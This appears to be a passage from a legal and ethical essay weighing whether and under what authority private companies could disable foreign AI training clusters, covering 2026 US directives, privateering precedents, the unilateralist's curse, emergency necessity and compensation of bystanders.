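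According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its June directive about AI in national security, accountability runs through a chain of command from the American people and their president to the warfighter, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their obligations. That is a good principle, but it doesn't ensure that the people who must answer for an operation can control it. If a commander can't find out why an agent attacked a particular machine, they can't do much to prevent the next mistake, even if they take the blame for this one.

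### The August memorandum and the September order

Neither of two recent presidential documents authorizes a company to disable a foreign AI cluster. The hacking program in one of them, a memorandum, covers only foreign criminal groups outside government. That excludes projects run by a foreign ministry or army, as well as private laboratories that break no law, however frightening their research.

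A private laboratory accused of spying is the borderline case, because Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) lists economic espionage among common cyber-enabled crimes. Even if the program covered such a laboratory, the memorandum's limit on the use of force would probably rule out wrecking the cooling equipment. The White House text also requires the program to respect the country's international obligations. The rules for confirming that a target is a criminal group must follow a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell how strictly officials will apply that requirement.

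The executive order of September 29, 2026 is less relevant here than it sounds. It requires federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress. On the same occasion, the president and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

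The order's renaming of the technology doesn't authorize anyone to attack it, but could complicate a legislator's effort to permit action against dangerous projects. Under the order's definition, a law aimed at foreign "super intelligence" would cover a translation app. Congress would have to specify which systems are dangerous, perhaps by what they can do or how much computing power was used to train them.

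### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Under United States law | Attribution to the United States | Main objection |
|--|--|--|--|
| Unauthorized | A crime under the hacking statute, and possibly under the laws against private attacks on foreign countries | No, unless the government adopts the attack as its own | A company, possibly a competitor, decides alone whom to attack |
| Deniable | A crime for the company; officials who request it without a finding break the covert action statute | Yes, if someone can prove that officials instructed or controlled it | The officials who wanted the attack have arranged not to answer for it |
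| Contracted | Probably barred as inherently governmental work; the Pentagon's instruction plainly bars it | Yes | A private company exercises sovereign power |
| Commissioned | Lawful if Congress authorizes it by statute | Probably, even if the company exceeds its letter | The company chooses when and how to attack, and no court can undo a mistake |

An unauthorized attack has the weakest legal position but is the simplest to assess. Prosecutors could use the hacking statute without having to persuade a court that a few engineers at their desks are a military expedition under section 960. The greater danger is that the foreign government might retaliate against the United States. It would see an attack from an American company's computers in the United States and have no good way of telling whether Washington had asked for it, even if American officials had not known about it beforehand.

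The deniable arrangement is meant to produce the same confusion. It is worse in one respect, because officials encouraged a company they could have stopped. It also gives the company very little protection, since the people who asked for the attack have strong reasons to let prosecutors proceed.

The contracted arrangement at least produces a record of who approved what. If the government had a right to attack, this arrangement would also be the easiest of the four to fix, because the company could build the tools and military personnel could use them. A company that carried out the break-in itself would also risk prosecution by an American state. Federal officers are generally immune from state criminal charges for carrying out their duties, but Cooper and Chertoff note that this protection may not extend to private companies.

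Congress could remove most of the domestic obstacles for a commissioned company, including the hacking statute. But a letter of marque is poorly suited to disabling a foreign AI project. Medieval merchants who asked for one had to show that foreigners had robbed them, and the privateers of 1812 had a declared enemy. Neither justification applies to a law-abiding laboratory in a country at peace with the United States. The company would also have nothing to capture, and without a bounty, its most likely motive would be to get rid of a competitor. No court could restore a ruined cluster or a deleted model to its owner, as a prize court could with a captured ship.

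So the arrangement with the strongest legal basis under US law gives officials less control over each attack than a contract would, and the United States would probably have to answer to other countries for whatever the company did.

### Acting without permission in an emergency

Suppose a company's engineers become convinced that a foreign training run will soon produce an AI that nobody can control. They warn Washington and the foreign government, but neither acts. The engineers have a way into the cluster. Must they still obey the law if they expect everyone to die as a result?

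If the engineers are right about the danger, and right that only they can stop it, their lack of authority seems a poor reason to do nothing. Most people think a passerby may break down a door without a warrant to save a child from a fire, and the stakes here are far higher. Even Dorfman and Harel, who oppose hiring contractors for a state's own wars, think anyone may fight to save strangers from a massacre.

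But the example assumes nearly everything that would be in dispute. The passerby can see the fire, whereas the engineers have a prediction about a system that doesn't yet exist, and other experts will probably disagree. The engineers would also have to be right that the attack will help. It might just delay the project by a few months and convince its government to rebuild in secret with less attention to safety.

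The risk grows with the number of companies that can make this decision. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. If any one of several groups can act alone, the group with the most extreme estimate decides for all of them. Suppose ten fairly careful companies can each disable the cluster, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it must. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks by mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

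If the emergency argument is accepted as a general rule, it applies to foreign companies too. A Chinese firm that sincerely believed an American laboratory was about to destroy the world would have the same permission to attack it. It would also be hard to tell a sincere attacker from one that wanted to hold back a rival.

These replies are reasons not to give anyone permission in advance, though they don't prove that the engineers would be wrong to act in the imagined case. The government can still show mercy afterward. Captain Little had to pay for seizing the *Flying Fish* on unlawful orders, but Congress later reimbursed him. Engineers who really had saved the world could reasonably hope for a pardon, and the prospect of a trial would make others think harder about their evidence. This safeguard is far from perfect. A jury acquitted William Walker after his invasion of Mexico, and another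 might also acquit a company that had wrecked an unpopular foreign laboratory by mistake.

### What permission from Washington cannot fix

Permission from the American government would answer several objections to letting a company do this. Officials who examined the evidence could reduce the risk that the company was attacking a competitor out of self-interest. A vote in Congress would give American citizens a say in an attack that might bring retaliation on them. If ten companies all needed the same approval, the most alarmed one could no longer decide for everyone by acting alone.

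A vote by Congress would do much less for the people in the targeted country. The laboratory's owners and staff, and anyone else who depended on the cluster, didn't elect the Congress that voted to destroy it. Cordelli objects to private power because it subjects people to someone else's one-sided will. For these foreigners, an order from the American president is also one-sided, and it makes little difference whether a soldier or a contractor carries it out.

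The people harmed by such an attack don't all have equally strong complaints. Someone who knowingly puts millions of lives at risk can't complain much when others use proportionate means to stop it, and on Fabre's view this is true no matter who employs the person who does so. A technician who believed the project was safe has a stronger complaint. A hospital that happens to share the project's cooling plant has the strongest, because it did nothing to create the danger. American approval doesn't change any of this. If the attack is justified against these people, it must be because of the danger itself and the lack of a gentler way to avert it.

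Compensation could meet part of the bystanders' claim. In 1910 the Minnesota Supreme Court decided a case about a ship that had damaged a dock when its crew kept it tied there during a violent storm. The court accepted that the crew had been right to stay but made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The international rules on necessity similarly leave open a claim for compensation. If an American government disabled the cluster to protect everyone, it could compensate the hospital even if it insisted that the attack was lawful.

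Money doesn't give the foreign public a say in the decision, but their own government's consent could, at least if that government represented them. So could a treaty that limited AI projects and provided for inspections. In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international agreement that states would enforce, if necessary by bombing a data center that violated it. The Security Council could also authorize force, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto an operation against their own projects, so this would work only against smaller countries.

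A treaty might leave some work for companies, such as building monitoring equipment or helping inspectors understand what they found. But no government is likely to sign a treaty that applies only to its own laboratories, so the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into American clusters and accept that they might order a cluster to shut down.
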